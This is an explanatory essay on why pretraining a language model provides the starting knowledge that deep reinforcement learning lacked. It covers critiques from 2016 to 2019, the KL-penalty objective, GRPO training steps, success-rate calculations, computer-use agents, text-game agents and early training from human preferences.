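# Pretrained language models as the prior that deep reinforcement learning lacked

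## What did critics say was wrong with deep reinforcement learning between 2016 and 2019?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the outcome. Nobody tells it which action would have been best, but over many attempts it comes to favour actions that brought more reward. Programs have learned this way to play video games, beat champions at Go and make simulated robots run.

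Between 2016 and 2019, several researchers, some of them practitioners, argued that deep reinforcement learning needed an absurd amount of experience, and that much of it was wasted because every agent started with no knowledge. Developers have since applied reinforcement learning to large language models, which can already write, calculate and program before they earn their first reward. Whether this new starting point answers the old objections depends on what they were. One objection was that agents learn slowly and another was that they know little when they begin, and critics often did not separate the two.

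### The learning loop

*Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017), a DeepMind paper on Atari games from which critics later took some of their best numbers, describes the standard reinforcement learning loop. At each step, the environment (here a game emulator) gives the agent an observation, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns a reward and the next observation. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. An episode, or rollout, is one complete attempt at the task, such as one game from start to finish. The agent tries to collect as much total reward as it can, usually with a discount that makes distant rewards count for less than immediate ones.

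Deep reinforcement learning puts a neural network with many layers inside this loop. In the deep Q-network, or DQN, which DeepMind introduced in 2013 and extended in 2015, the network takes in raw pixels and estimates how much future reward each joystick action will bring. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes acts at random in case it has undervalued another action. It stores its last million steps. Training samples from these steps and adjusts the network's weights slightly, so that the estimate for the action taken moves towards the reward that followed plus the estimate for the best next action.

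Training starts from scratch with random weights, so the network's first estimates are worthless. DQN begins by choosing every action at random and makes no updates for its first 200,000 frames, nearly an hour of play at Atari's 60 frames per second.

Choosing actions at random works well enough when rewards are frequent, but it works badly when rewards are sparse, meaning the agent gets one only at the goal. Suppose a game gives a reward only after ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time. An agent choosing at random will succeed about once in a million attempts and learn almost nothing from the failures. The standard example became the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must string together many actions before scoring any points. Designers can instead write a shaped reward, which rises as the agent gets closer to the goal, but a badly shaped reward causes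 other problems.

### Two meanings of "prior"

Critics said the agents lacked a prior. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability distribution over the possibilities before seeing the evidence. People in reinforcement learning use the word more loosely for whatever a learner brings to a task before its first reward, and in particular for a policy that already behaves sensibly when training starts. A language model gets such a policy from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text.

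For one common training recipe the two meanings coincide. The recipe rewards a language model for good text and charges it a penalty for drifting away from the pretrained model's probabilities. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that this procedure approximates a Bayesian update, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) gives the ideal end point of the training as a formula:

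π\*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Here x is a piece of text, π₀(x) is its probability under the pretrained model, r(x) is its reward, β sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reward, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.2, the exponential multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 148. How much this helps depends on the prior. A model that was right one time in a hundred ends up right about 60% of the time, while one that was right one time in a million ends up right about once in 6,700.

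The equivalence depends on the penalty. Korbak and Perez point out that without it, maximising the reward collapses the model onto a degenerate distribution. The pretrained model is then a prior only in the loose sense of a starting point. That loose sense also fits most of the argument from 2016 to 2019, when the agents in question had no useful starting policy.

### How much experience the agents needed

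*Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018), a long blog post published that February, gave the fullest list of complaints, drawing on Irpan's experience at Google Brain and in robotics. Its first complaint was poor sample efficiency, meaning that learners needed too much experience to reach a given level of performance. It also covered badly designed rewards, unstable training and policies that failed outside the exact setting they had trained in.

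Irpan took the main figures from the *Rainbow* paper, in which Hessel and colleagues combined DQN with six later improvements and trained a separate agent on each of 57 Atari games. They scored each game with random play at 0% and a human expert's average at 100%, then tracked the median across all the games. Most people pick up an Atari game within a few minutes, but by Irpan's reading of the learning curves, Rainbow's median passed 100% only after about 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play per game. The previous record holder had needed 70 million frames, about 324 hours, and the 2015 DQN had still not reached 100% at 200 million, which is more than 900 hours.

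The figure of 18 million frames is an estimate from a chart. In their text, Hessel and colleagues say that Rainbow matched DQN's final performance after 7 million frames and overtook the best final score of every earlier method within 44 million. Each action lasts for four frames, so 18 million frames amount to 4.5 million decisions. A median of 100% also leaves about half of the games below the human mark. None of this makes Rainbow compare much better with people. Its final median of 223% was a good result by the standards of its day, and Irpan presented it as one, but the complaint was about how much training it took.

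Deep reinforcement learning also needed a lot of training outside Atari. A popular set of simulated robot tasks, built on the physics simulator MuJoCo, took between 10^5 and 10^7 steps to learn, even though the agent received the position and velocity of every joint directly and did not have to infer anything from images. A DeepMind project that taught simulated bodies to run obstacle courses used 64 workers for more than 100 hours, which Irpan put at 6,400 processor hours, assuming one processor per worker.

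Irpan acknowledged that sample efficiency hardly matters when experience is easy to generate, as it often is in games. In most real settings experience is harder to generate, and there deep reinforcement learning "faces an uphill battle". As an example of better sample efficiency, Irpan cited a system for designing neural networks that found state-of-the-art designs after 12,800 trials. Its reward was the accuracy of each finished network, so even a gain of one percentage point changed the reward. The number of trials a task requires thus depends on how informative each reward is, as well as on the learning algorithm.

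### The Frostbite comparison

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, the cognitive scientists Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) compared DQN with a professional gamer on the Atari game Frostbite, in which the player hops across moving ice floes to build an igloo before time runs out. DQN trained on 200 million frames, or about 924 hours of play, while the gamer practised for about two hours. Despite having nearly 500 times as much experience, DQN scored less than 10% of what the gamer did.

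Later variants of DQN reached 83% and then 96% of the human score, but they learned slowly. The 83% version was below 3.5% after two hours, when random play already gives about 1.5%, and it reached 19% after 116 hours and 46% after 231. Two of the paper's authors tried the game after watching about two minutes of expert play on YouTube. One scored 3,520 points after roughly five minutes of practice and 7,810 after fifteen, and the other reached 6,710 within twenty, while the gamer's average was 4,335. DQN plays for an hour before its first update, which is longer than the two authors' practice combined.

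Lake and colleagues call that last trial informal. It compared single sessions by two players, who had thought hard about the game, with an average over thirty sessions. DQN had reached human level or better on 29 of its 49 games, but they chose Frostbite, which gave it particular trouble because the player has to plan several moves ahead. Frostbite shows how wide the gap could be, but the Rainbow median is a better guide to the typical game.

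A reviewer of the paper objected that comparing people with DQN on Frostbite was unfair. People bring years of other games and a lifetime of handling objects, while DQN starts with nothing, so the two are solving different tasks. Lake and colleagues agreed, and saw the objection as restating their own point. "People never start completely from scratch," they wrote, and they called this the secret of human success. They wanted machines to have a comparable start, with an intuitive grasp of physics and of other minds, causal models of how things work, and the ability to recombine old knowledge for new problems.

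Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, also called deep learning as a whole "data hungry", noting that people can learn a new concept from a definition and one example. On reinforcement learning, Marcus added that an Atari agent could fail at Breakout when experimenters changed only the height of the paddle.

### Starting from nothing

Andrey Kurenkov, then a graduate student at Stanford, wrote a two-part essay criticizing deep reinforcement learning for starting without prior knowledge. The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning’s foundational flaw* (2018) opens with an allegory. A friend invites you to play a board game, and you have never played a game of any kind. The friend tells you which moves are legal but not what they mean or how anyone wins. You lose thousands of times, gradually notice patterns in your losses, and narrowly win a game after some weeks. People would ordinarily ask for an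 explanation instead. Kurenkov calls learning this way, from the reward alone with neither instructions nor earlier experience, "pure RL".

Kurenkov's essay criticized how much training the method's most celebrated results had required. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program that learned Go without human games, needed a day of training and thousands of lifetimes' worth of games to reach an Elo rating of zero, a level Kurenkov thought even the weakest human player reaches easily. OpenAI's bots for the team video game Dota 2 had trained on thousands of years of play, using 256 graphics processors and 128,000 processor cores.

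One argument for learning from scratch is that an agent without human preconceptions may become better than humans, as AlphaGo Zero did. Kurenkov replied that prior knowledge need not limit how good an agent becomes, and that AlphaGo Zero could probably have reached the same strength if it had started from human games or other board games. That is plausible, but his essay offers no experiment in which an agent did so.

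In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues at Berkeley tried to measure how much of the human advantage comes from prior knowledge. They used a small platform game in which a robot has to reach a princess, with no reward until it gets there. Forty people finished it in just under a minute on average, with about 3,000 key presses. Forty others played the same game redrawn with meaningless textures, and took two minutes and about 6,500 presses. Standard agents were too slow to finish either version, so the team used one with a built-in bonus for curiosity. It took about 4 million actions on each version, because the original images were as meaningless to it as the redrawn ones.

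The main experiment used a larger game, with a key, a door, ladders, spikes and an enemy. The researchers made several versions with the same rules and layout, and hid a different kind of visual cue in each. A different group of 120 people played each version. The larger game was too hard for agents at the time, so the results in the agent column below come from versions of the smaller game.

| What the redrawn game hid or changed | Minutes to finish (people) | Deaths (people) | Change in the agent's learning time |
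|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 | – |
| What objects are: plain blocks replace them | 4.3 | 11.1 | No significant change |
| Where one can walk and climb | 4.7 | 10.7 | No significant change |
| Meanings reversed: enemy drawn as a coin, ladder as fire | 6.1 | 13.7 | Not tested |
| That similar-looking things behave alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | Nearly doubled |
| Which things are objects: decoy blocks everywhere | 7.7 | 20.2 | No significant change |
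| All four kinds of cue at once | 20 | 40 | Not tested |

People relied most on very general knowledge. Hiding which things were objects hurt their play more than hiding what each object was. When every cue was removed, their movements looked almost random, and so many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25. The agent did worse only when visual similarity was removed, which Dubey and colleagues attribute to its convolutional network, since such networks treat similar patches of an image alike. So the agent did have one prior, built into its architecture.

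The results support the critics, though less strongly than the headline comparison of two minutes against twenty suggests. In the small game, the agent needed about 1,300 times as many actions as people did. Removing the familiar pictures cut that ratio to about 600. Players still knew that games have goals, that things fall, and that the left arrow moves them left. Some of the remaining gap must come from such knowledge. Some may also come from people learning more from each attempt, and the experiment cannot separate the two. The agent's figures also slightly overstate its performance, because they average only the five runs that succeeded.

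Prior knowledge can also hurt performance, as the same team showed with a simpler game containing a robot, a princess and hidden rewards. Thirty people walked straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Slow learning and an empty start

In *Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow*, a DeepMind reply to the critics, Botvinick, Ritter and colleagues (2019) accepted that early deep reinforcement learning was slow and gave two reasons. The first is incremental adjustment. Each update to a network's weights has to be small, because a large one would overwrite what the network learned before, so the network learns only a little from any single experience. The second is weak inductive bias. A network with random weights can fit an enormous range of patterns and favours hardly any of them, so it needs a lot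 of data to settle on the right one. A learner with stronger assumptions learns faster, provided the assumptions are true of the task.

An agent's use of experience and its prior knowledge can improve independently. Rainbow started from random weights, as DQN had, and matched DQN's final performance with about a thirtieth of the frames. That gain came from better use of experience, with no added knowledge. Actor-Mimic, an experiment that Lake and colleagues discuss, added prior knowledge instead. Its network first learned 13 Atari games by imitating expert networks, with about 18.5 hours of play per game, and then moved on to new games. There it took one or two million frames to reach scores that a DQN starting from scratch might reach after four or five million. The head start on related games thus reduced the frames needed by a factor of perhaps two to five, but the agent still needed hours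 of play where a person needs a few minutes.

Botvinick and colleagues proposed a remedy for each source of slowness. They recommended an explicit memory of past events to address incremental adjustment, because the agent can consult the memory without waiting for its weights to change. They recommended metalearning, or learning to learn, to address weak bias. In metalearning, a network trains slowly on a family of related tasks until it can learn new tasks in that family quickly. They stressed that fast learning in both remedies depends on earlier slow learning. The memory, for example, is useful only if the network has already learned which situations resemble each other. On this account, a good prior still has to be learned from experience, but that learning happens earlier and many later tasks can share it.

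In 2016, Lake and colleagues responded to a suggestion from other researchers that a network "pre-trained" on as much experience as a person has might generalise like one. They sympathised with the hope but doubted that it was realistic. They wrote that building the right representations by gradient descent in a fixed architecture might be unfeasible however much data there was. Of all the positions critics took in these years, this one comes closest to a prediction about large-scale pretraining, which researchers later tested with language models.

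### The remedies on offer in 2018

Irpan ended with nine ways deep reinforcement learning might improve. Some, such as faster hardware and rewards learned from human ratings, had little to do with what the agent knows at the start. Another was to give the agent more to learn from than the reward alone, which Irpan described as adding cherries to the cake, after Yann LeCun's 2016 comparison. Three of the nine concerned the agent's starting knowledge.

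One proposed remedy was to use reinforcement learning "just as the fine-tuning step". The first AlphaGo did this, learning to imitate human Go moves before improving through reinforcement learning. Irpan described the approach as starting from "a reasonable prior, instead of a random one", and using another method to find that prior. Another proposed remedy was transfer, which reuses what an agent has learned on one task to speed up learning on the next. Irpan thought transfer was certainly the future, but observed that it is hard to transfer skills that an agent cannot reliably learn.

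The third was good priors in general. Reinforcement learning algorithms apply to any task that fits the formal loop, but this generality means they need more samples. A prior suited to the real world would speed up learning on realistic tasks and slow it on bizarre ones, which Irpan was glad to accept because nobody needs an agent that can learn every conceivable task. Such a prior would be very hard to design by hand, so Irpan hoped to learn it from data through metalearning. For example, a warehouse robot could learn a general prior for navigation and then be fine-tuned for its particular warehouse. The Gradient's *How to fix reinforcement learning*, the second half of Kurenkov's essay, also put metalearning first, together with agents that take instructions for a new task instead of inferring the goal from rewards.

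Irpan called the missing ingredient an "ImageNet for control". ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and by 2018 anyone could adapt a network trained on it to a new image task with modest effort, but control had no equivalent. OpenAI had tried to build one with Universe, a large collection of games and other software for agents to practise on, but Irpan had heard that it was too difficult to achieve much with.

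Irpan did not suggest that the prior might come from predicting text, but one of the works his post cites for the fine-tuning recipe was close to the idea. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a network to predict the next note in a melody and treated its predictions as a "prior policy". They then applied reinforcement learning, with rewards for following the rules of music theory and a penalty for straying from the original network. Korbak and Perez later interpreted this penalised objective as Bayesian updating. A second version wrote molecules as strings of characters. Jaques and colleagues also list earlier translation and dialogue systems that started with a network trained on text and then used reinforcement learning, an order they explain by the difficulty of training by reinforcement from scratch.

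## How does a pretrained start change what reinforcement learning has to do?

Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that already brings some reward. An agent with random weights must first find that behaviour by chance, and on a hard task it may never do so. A pretrained language model may succeed in one attempt out of twenty before reinforcement learning begins, so training only has to make an occasional success common. For example, OpenAI tried to teach computer use from scratch in 2016, whereas developers now teach it to pretrained language models.

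### Computer use from two starts

OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) announced the platform that Irpan later described as a failed attempt at an "ImageNet for control". The platform gave agents about a thousand games, browser tasks and other programs to practise on. Agents saw the screen's pixels and sent keyboard and mouse commands, as a person would. A set of 80 small browser tasks, Mini World of Bits, ranged from clicking a particular button to replying to a contact in a simulated email program.

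OpenAI knew that starting from nothing was a problem. The announcement says that new agents usually "twitch randomly" through tens of millions of trials, and OpenAI hoped that practice on many tasks would give agents knowledge they could reuse on new ones. In the first experiments, reinforcement learning worked on Pong and several racing games, but on some browser tasks the agents had trouble finding any rewarded actions. OpenAI could solve those tasks with behavioural cloning, which trains a network to copy recorded human actions.

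A rough calculation shows why random clicking fails on such tasks. The small web pages measured 160 by 210 pixels, so a button of 40 by 20 pixels filled about one forty-second of the page, and an agent would soon hit it by chance. Forwarding an email takes three such clicks in the right order. If any stray click makes the attempt fail, random clicking succeeds about once in 74,000 tries. The agent also has to type an address. If it picks each of ten characters at random from 30 keys, it completes the whole task about once in 4 × 10^19 attempts.

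In *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) moved on to real websites. Crowdworkers wrote questions and recorded themselves answering them with keyboard and mouse, and the team stored the web traffic so agents could practise offline. The agents first learned to imitate the recordings, then trained on rewards, after which they completed a range of the tasks.

Copying a few demonstrations helps an agent mainly in situations close to the ones demonstrated. Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, had an agent copy ten human demonstrations of each small browser task and then trained it on rewards. The agent succeeded 0% of the time at ticking a list of five to twelve named checkboxes. Agents trained this way tended to press Submit too soon, probably because every demonstration included that click, while the boxes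 to tick kept changing.

The researchers then used the demonstrations to limit the agent's exploration. They extracted a rough workflow from each one, such as clicking an email title, clicking Forward, typing an address and clicking Send, and let the agent try only actions that fitted a workflow. Success on the checkbox task rose from 0% to 84%, and on a set of email tasks from 43% to 99%. The workflows acted as a narrow prior, and people had to demonstrate every new kind of task. The team had also made exploration easier by letting the agent read the page's structure and limiting its typing to words from its instructions.

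Andrej Karpathy, who had worked on Universe agents at OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that the project had come "way too early" (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). An agent that presses keys and clicks at random finds rewards too rarely to learn from them, however much computing power its developers use. Karpathy thought the missing part was the network's "power of representation", which now comes from pretraining. Developers still train agents to use computers, but they start with a language model.

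These newer agents can do much longer tasks. *OSWorld*, a benchmark of 369 tasks in real desktop and web applications, reported that people could complete about 72% of them and the best model at the time about 12%. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 83.4% by September 2026. *OSWorld2.0* (Yuan, 2026) introduced 108 harder tasks, which take people a median of 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 on the original benchmark.

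OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports a partial score of 72.6% on the tasks in this harder set that work without internet access. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* explains that each task has about 27 weighted checkpoints, and the partial score is the average fraction an agent passes. Agents complete a much smaller share of tasks in full.

Today's agents differ from those of 2016 in more than their pretrained start. They also have far larger networks, far more computing power, and better training methods. Their scores show that agents with a pretrained start can learn computer use, but not how much of the improvement came from pretraining. Pretraining's contribution is easier to see in a single training step.

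### One training step

Much of the current work uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result. In *Lecture 5* of a course on training language models, Lambert gives a simple example where the model has to add up the prime numbers below 20 and earns a reward of 1 if its final number is 77.

A popular algorithm for this kind of training is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model first writes a group of answers to the same question, say 16. It draws each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the answers differ. A program grades them. The algorithm then works out each answer's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the group:

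A_i = (r_i − m) / s

Here r_i is the reward of answer i, m is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Finally, the algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that tokens in right answers become more likely and tokens in wrong answers less likely, in proportion to the advantage. Clipping limits how far one step can change a token's probability. The model then answers new questions with the adjusted weights.

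A rare success has a large effect in this scheme. If only one of the 16 answers is right, its advantage is +3.87, while each wrong answer gets −0.26. But if all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0. The rewards then provide no gradient, meaning no direction for changing the weights. The same happens when all 16 succeed.

Groups like these waste computing power. For Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert helped to build, generating answers took 5 to 14 times as much computation as learning from them. To reduce this waste, Lambert says, developers commonly try each question on the model several times beforehand and keep those it gets right roughly 20% to 80% of the time. At either end of that range, 97% of groups of 16 contain both right and wrong answers. Some teams also discard groups in which every answer passes or every answer fails, and sample replacements. With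 a randomly initialised network, developers would have no questions to keep, because its success rate on any written problem of this kind is practically zero.

### The chance of a first success

How close to zero depends on the length of the answer and the number of possible tokens. Suppose a task has one correct answer, exactly 20 tokens long, and the model chooses from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. A network that picks tokens at random writes that answer with probability

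(1/50,000)^20 ≈ 10^-94

A learner making a billion attempts every second since the Big Bang would have made about 4 × 10^26 attempts by now. If a pretrained model instead gives each correct token a probability of 0.7, given the correct tokens before it, its chance is

0.7^20 ≈ 0.0008

or about 8 in 10,000. On average it succeeds once in about 1,250 attempts, which a developer can easily afford.

Real tasks usually have many right answers. A proof can state the same sum in different words, and many different programs can pass the same tests. Even if 10^18 different strings of 20 tokens were correct, the random network's chance of producing one would be only about 10^-76. The pretrained model's chance also rises above 8 in 10,000, because that figure covered only one exact wording.

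Researchers use the word coverage for how much probability the starting model gives to good answers. Lambert connects it with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At a success rate of 5%, a group of 16 answers has a 56% chance of containing at least one right answer. At 0.1%, the chance falls to 1.6%, so the model learns nothing from about 62 groups out of 63. Reinforcement learning can therefore start from a model that fails 95% of the time, even though that model would look useless in an ordinary test.

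No learning algorithm can shorten the wait for a first success if it draws its attempts from the starting model and learns only from the final reward. The wait averages 1/p attempts, where p is the model's chance of success on each attempt. Developers can get around this limit by rewarding partial progress, beginning with easier problems, adding a bonus for exploring new situations or providing demonstrations. Jason Wei, who worked on deep research at OpenAI, writes in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning* that imitation is useful to "bootstrap to nonzero pass rate". After that, Wei prefers to let a model learn from its own attempts, because its strengths differ from those of the people it would copy.

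Coverage shrinks quickly as tasks grow longer. If a task requires 30 correct actions and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the task in about 4% of attempts. For a task of 318 actions, the average number of tool calls that Yuan reports, it would need 99% accuracy per action to succeed as often. Agents can notice and repair many of their mistakes, so the real requirement is less strict. Even so, a start that is good enough for short browser tasks may give almost no successes on work that takes a person an hour or two.

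### How far a reward can shift the starting model

Finding a success and making it common are separate problems. The previous section gave a formula for the ideal end point of training with a penalty for drifting away from the pretrained model. A short derivation, in the same symbols, shows where it comes from. The training objective is the average reward minus the penalty:

J(π) = Σ π(x) r(x) − β Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π₀(x))

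The formula for π\*, the ideal end point, gives the reward as r(x) = β log(π\*(x)/π₀(x)) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π\*(x))

The first term does not depend on the policy. The sum in the second term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the "KL" in KL penalty, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*.

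The table uses the earlier example, in which β is 0.2 and the odds of success rise 148-fold. It compares the end point of training with the work needed to find a first success.

| Success rate at the start | Chance of at least one success in 16 attempts | Attempts for a 95% chance of one success | Ideal success rate after training, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97% | 14 | 97% |
| 5% | 56% | 59 | 89% |
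| 1% | 15% | 299 | 60% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | about 3,000 | 13% |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | about 30,000 | 1.5% |
| 0 | 0 | never | 0 |

Multiplying a success rate of zero by 148 still gives zero. In practice a language model gives every string some tiny probability, but 148 times 10^-94 is still too small to be useful.

The right-hand column depends on the choice of β. With β = 0.05, the odds rise by a factor of nearly 500 million, so even a success rate of one in a million would reach 99.8%. The attempts column does not change, because a weaker penalty doesn't help produce the first success. The formula describes where training would end if the optimiser could evaluate every possible answer, but GRPO uses only the answers it has sampled.

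Many recent training runs have no such penalty. Lambert reports that developers usually set β to zero for mathematics problems that a model answers in one turn, since a program that checks the answer is harder to exploit than a learned reward. Nothing in the objective then keeps the model near its starting point, but its starting probabilities still determine which answers it samples first. Lambert adds that developers are now bringing the penalty back to keep training stable for agents on long tasks. Cursor used it to train its coding model Composer 2.

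### What the model learns from a success

Coverage lets a pretrained model get its first reward, but the model also has to learn something general from that reward. A network with random weights has no useful features for telling a lucky click from a sensible one. If it forwards an email by chance, an update can make those clicks more likely without teaching it anything about email. A pretrained network already represents buttons, messages and instructions similarly across many tasks, so an update on one example can also improve its behaviour on others. This is what Karpathy meant by the power of representation.

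In the interview, Karpathy says that pretraining on internet text gives a model both knowledge and general procedures for processing information. One such procedure is in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt without any change to the weights. Karpathy calls pretraining a "crappy evolution" because it supplies the kind of starting point that animals get from their genes. A zebra, for example, runs after its mother within minutes of birth, which it could hardly have learned to do by trial and error.

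Patel objected that evolution gives animals a method of learning but little knowledge, while pretraining mostly provides knowledge. Karpathy replied that pretraining provides both, and suggested that models may have too much knowledge. He thinks agents do poorly on tasks that differ from what is on the internet, and might do better if they remembered less and relied more on general problem-solving.

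Botvinick and colleagues distinguished slow learning from weak bias. Pretraining clearly gives a network a stronger bias. If it also teaches the network to learn from its context, it provides some of the fast learning that they hoped to get from metalearning. GRPO itself still adjusts the weights in small steps, as DQN did.

### Reasoning as an action

Pretraining on text gives a model good coverage of written answers. It is less obvious why it should help the model play games or use a mouse and keyboard, where the right actions look nothing like prose. Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed an explanation in April 2025.

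Yao (2025), in *The Second Half*, divides reinforcement learning into the algorithm, the environment and the prior. Researchers spent decades on algorithms, and OpenAI then put great effort into environments such as Universe. The company's agents never came close to solving computer use, and what they learned in one domain did not carry over to another. Yao concluded that they lacked the prior, which could come from language pretraining without any reinforcement learning.

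A language prior was not enough on its own. Yao's earlier text-game agent CALM used a pretrained language model, but it took millions of steps to improve at one game and could not transfer its skill to new ones. People do much better at new games, which Yao attributes to their ability to think before acting. A player in a dungeon can reason that the place is dangerous, a weapon would help, none is in sight and one may be inside a locked chest, and so decide to open that chest. These thoughts don't change the dungeon, but they connect an unfamiliar game with things the player already knows.

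Yao therefore treats reasoning as a kind of action. In classical reinforcement learning this seems a terrible idea, because there are endless possible thoughts and none of them earns a reward directly. Yao compares thoughts to empty boxes. If one of two boxes holds a million dollars, the expected gain from choosing one at random is $500,000. Adding infinitely many empty boxes reduces it to zero. Pretraining helps, Yao argues, because the model has already seen these boxes in many other games, and choosing some of them prepares it to find the one with the money.

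The analogy is loose, as Yao half admits by apologising for not fully making sense of the idea. Choosing an empty box uses up the only turn, while a thought takes time but leaves the choice open. A formula makes the point more exactly. If the model writes a thought z before it takes an action a in situation s, its chance of taking that action is

π(a | s) = Σ π(z | s) · π(a | s, z)

where the sum runs over all the thoughts it might write. Suppose a model picks the right action 2% of the time without thinking, and 50% of the time after a relevant thought. If it writes a relevant thought in one attempt out of five, and its other thoughts make no difference, its overall success rate is about 12%. The share of groups of 16 with at least one success rises from 28% to 86%. GRPO then reinforces the thought along with the action, since both are part of the same successful answer.

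The same change would not make the right action more likely in a network with random weights, because its thoughts would be meaningless strings. Reasoning helps only if the model already tends to write relevant thoughts and act on them. It can learn to do both from text in which people explain what they are doing.

Yao goes further and suggests that, with the right prior and reasoning among the actions, the algorithm "might be the most trivial part". That understates the engineering. Lambert says training stability still needs serious research, and lists many choices developers had to test, including how to clip updates and how to average the loss over answers of different lengths. Still, basic methods such as GRPO spread quickly once suitable models existed, which fits Yao's view that the prior had been the larger obstacle.

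### Parity, a case with a proof

Researchers have proved that reinforcement learning can build on reasoning that a model rarely uses, at least for a simple task called parity. The model must decide whether a string of d bits has an odd or even number of ones. Changing any one bit reverses the answer, so knowing all but one gives no hint of it. A network that must answer at once has no partial pattern to learn from, but the task is easy for a model that goes through the bits one at a time and keeps a running tally.

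Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026), in *How reinforcement learning after next-token prediction facilitates learning*, trained models on a mixture of short texts about the parity task and long ones that worked through the steps. When the long texts were rare, next-token prediction alone needed extreme amounts of data or computation to solve the task. Reinforcement learning after the same pretraining allowed the model to generalise.

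The GRPO step shows how this can happen. The pretrained model imitates the mixture, so it occasionally writes a worked solution. Suppose a group of 16 responses contains one correct worked solution and 15 bare guesses, about half of them correct. The average reward is close to 0.5, so the worked solution has a positive advantage, while the advantages of the guesses roughly cancel out. Over many groups, the model learns to write worked solutions more often, so its answers become longer and more accurate. Tsilivis and colleagues observed the same link between longer responses and better learning.

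For a simplified linear model, they proved that this recipe learns parity efficiently as long as the share of long texts, which contain worked solutions, is not exponentially small in d. For d = 50 bits, a share of one in 2^50 would mean about one worked solution in 10^15 texts, and the model would practically never write one for the reward to reinforce. A fixed share of 1% satisfies the condition for strings of any length. Pretraining therefore only has to make the model write worked solutions occasionally.

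The proof does not extend to the large transformers that developers train, and parity is much simpler than most mathematics. But Tsilivis and colleagues found the same effects when they trained Llama models on altered mixtures of standard mathematics problems.

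## How good must the pretrained model be before reinforcement learning works?

Reinforcement learning works only if the model already succeeds at the task occasionally and its attempts differ in ways that affect the result. Language models could write fluent prose by 2019, but they had little chance of winning a text game or solving a hard mathematics problem. Reinforcement learning for reasoning became widespread only in 2025. Researchers have since varied what a model learns beforehand while keeping the reinforcement learning the same, and found that small differences in the training text sometimes determine whether reinforcement learning works.

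### CALM, a text-game agent built on GPT-2

A text game describes a scene in words, and the player types commands. *Zork I* recognises 697 words, which allows more than 200 billion four-word commands, nearly all of them useless. *Keep CALM and Explore* (Yao, Rao and colleagues, 2020) used GPT-2, a language model released by OpenAI in 2019, to narrow the choice.

GPT-2 on its own could not produce commands that the text games accepted. CALM is GPT-2 trained further on transcripts of people playing hundreds of other text games. It proposed 30 commands for each situation, such as "move rug" in a room where a rug hides a trapdoor. A second network then learned from the game's points how much each proposed command was worth.

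Over 28 games that CALM had not been trained on, the agent averaged 9.4% of the maximum score, compared with 5.6% for an earlier agent with hand-written rules. The same design with a randomly initialised GPT-2 reached 6.8%, so pretraining helped. Choosing at random among the 30 proposed actions gave only 1.8%.

Yao later complained of slow learning and poor transfer. The paper reports a million steps per training run, with five runs for each game. The complaint about transfer applies to only half of the system. CALM's proposals carried over to new games, but the network that learned from rewards had to start again each time. Rewards never changed CALM itself, because the team kept it fixed to stop it from overfitting to one game. The network trained on rewards also learned poorly from its successes. If it had been able to repeat the best scores it found while exploring, its average score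 would have been 14.7%.

CALM tested a language prior as a filter on actions, but did not test training the language model directly with rewards. Yao drew the broader lesson in *The Second Half* that pretraining on text gave good priors for chat, but poorer ones for games and computer control, which are further from what people write on the internet.

### Training for style and helpfulness

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), one of the first experiments with reinforcement learning from human feedback on text, used rewards to train the language model directly. A 774-million-parameter GPT-2 wrote continuations of passages from books. People chose the best of four, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then trained GPT-2 to raise the predicted score, with the same kind of penalty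 for drifting from the original model that Jaques and colleagues had used for melodies.

The training used two million episodes of 24 tokens each, but only 5,000 human comparisons. People preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88% of the time when the goal was positive sentiment, and 86% when it was vivid description. Using 20,000 comparisons made no clear difference.

The pretrained model doesn't have to be very good for reinforcement learning to change its style, because a reward model gives every continuation a graded score. Some continuations are always a little more cheerful than others, so training can reinforce those from the first batch. But answers to a mathematics problem with one right answer are scored only as right or wrong.

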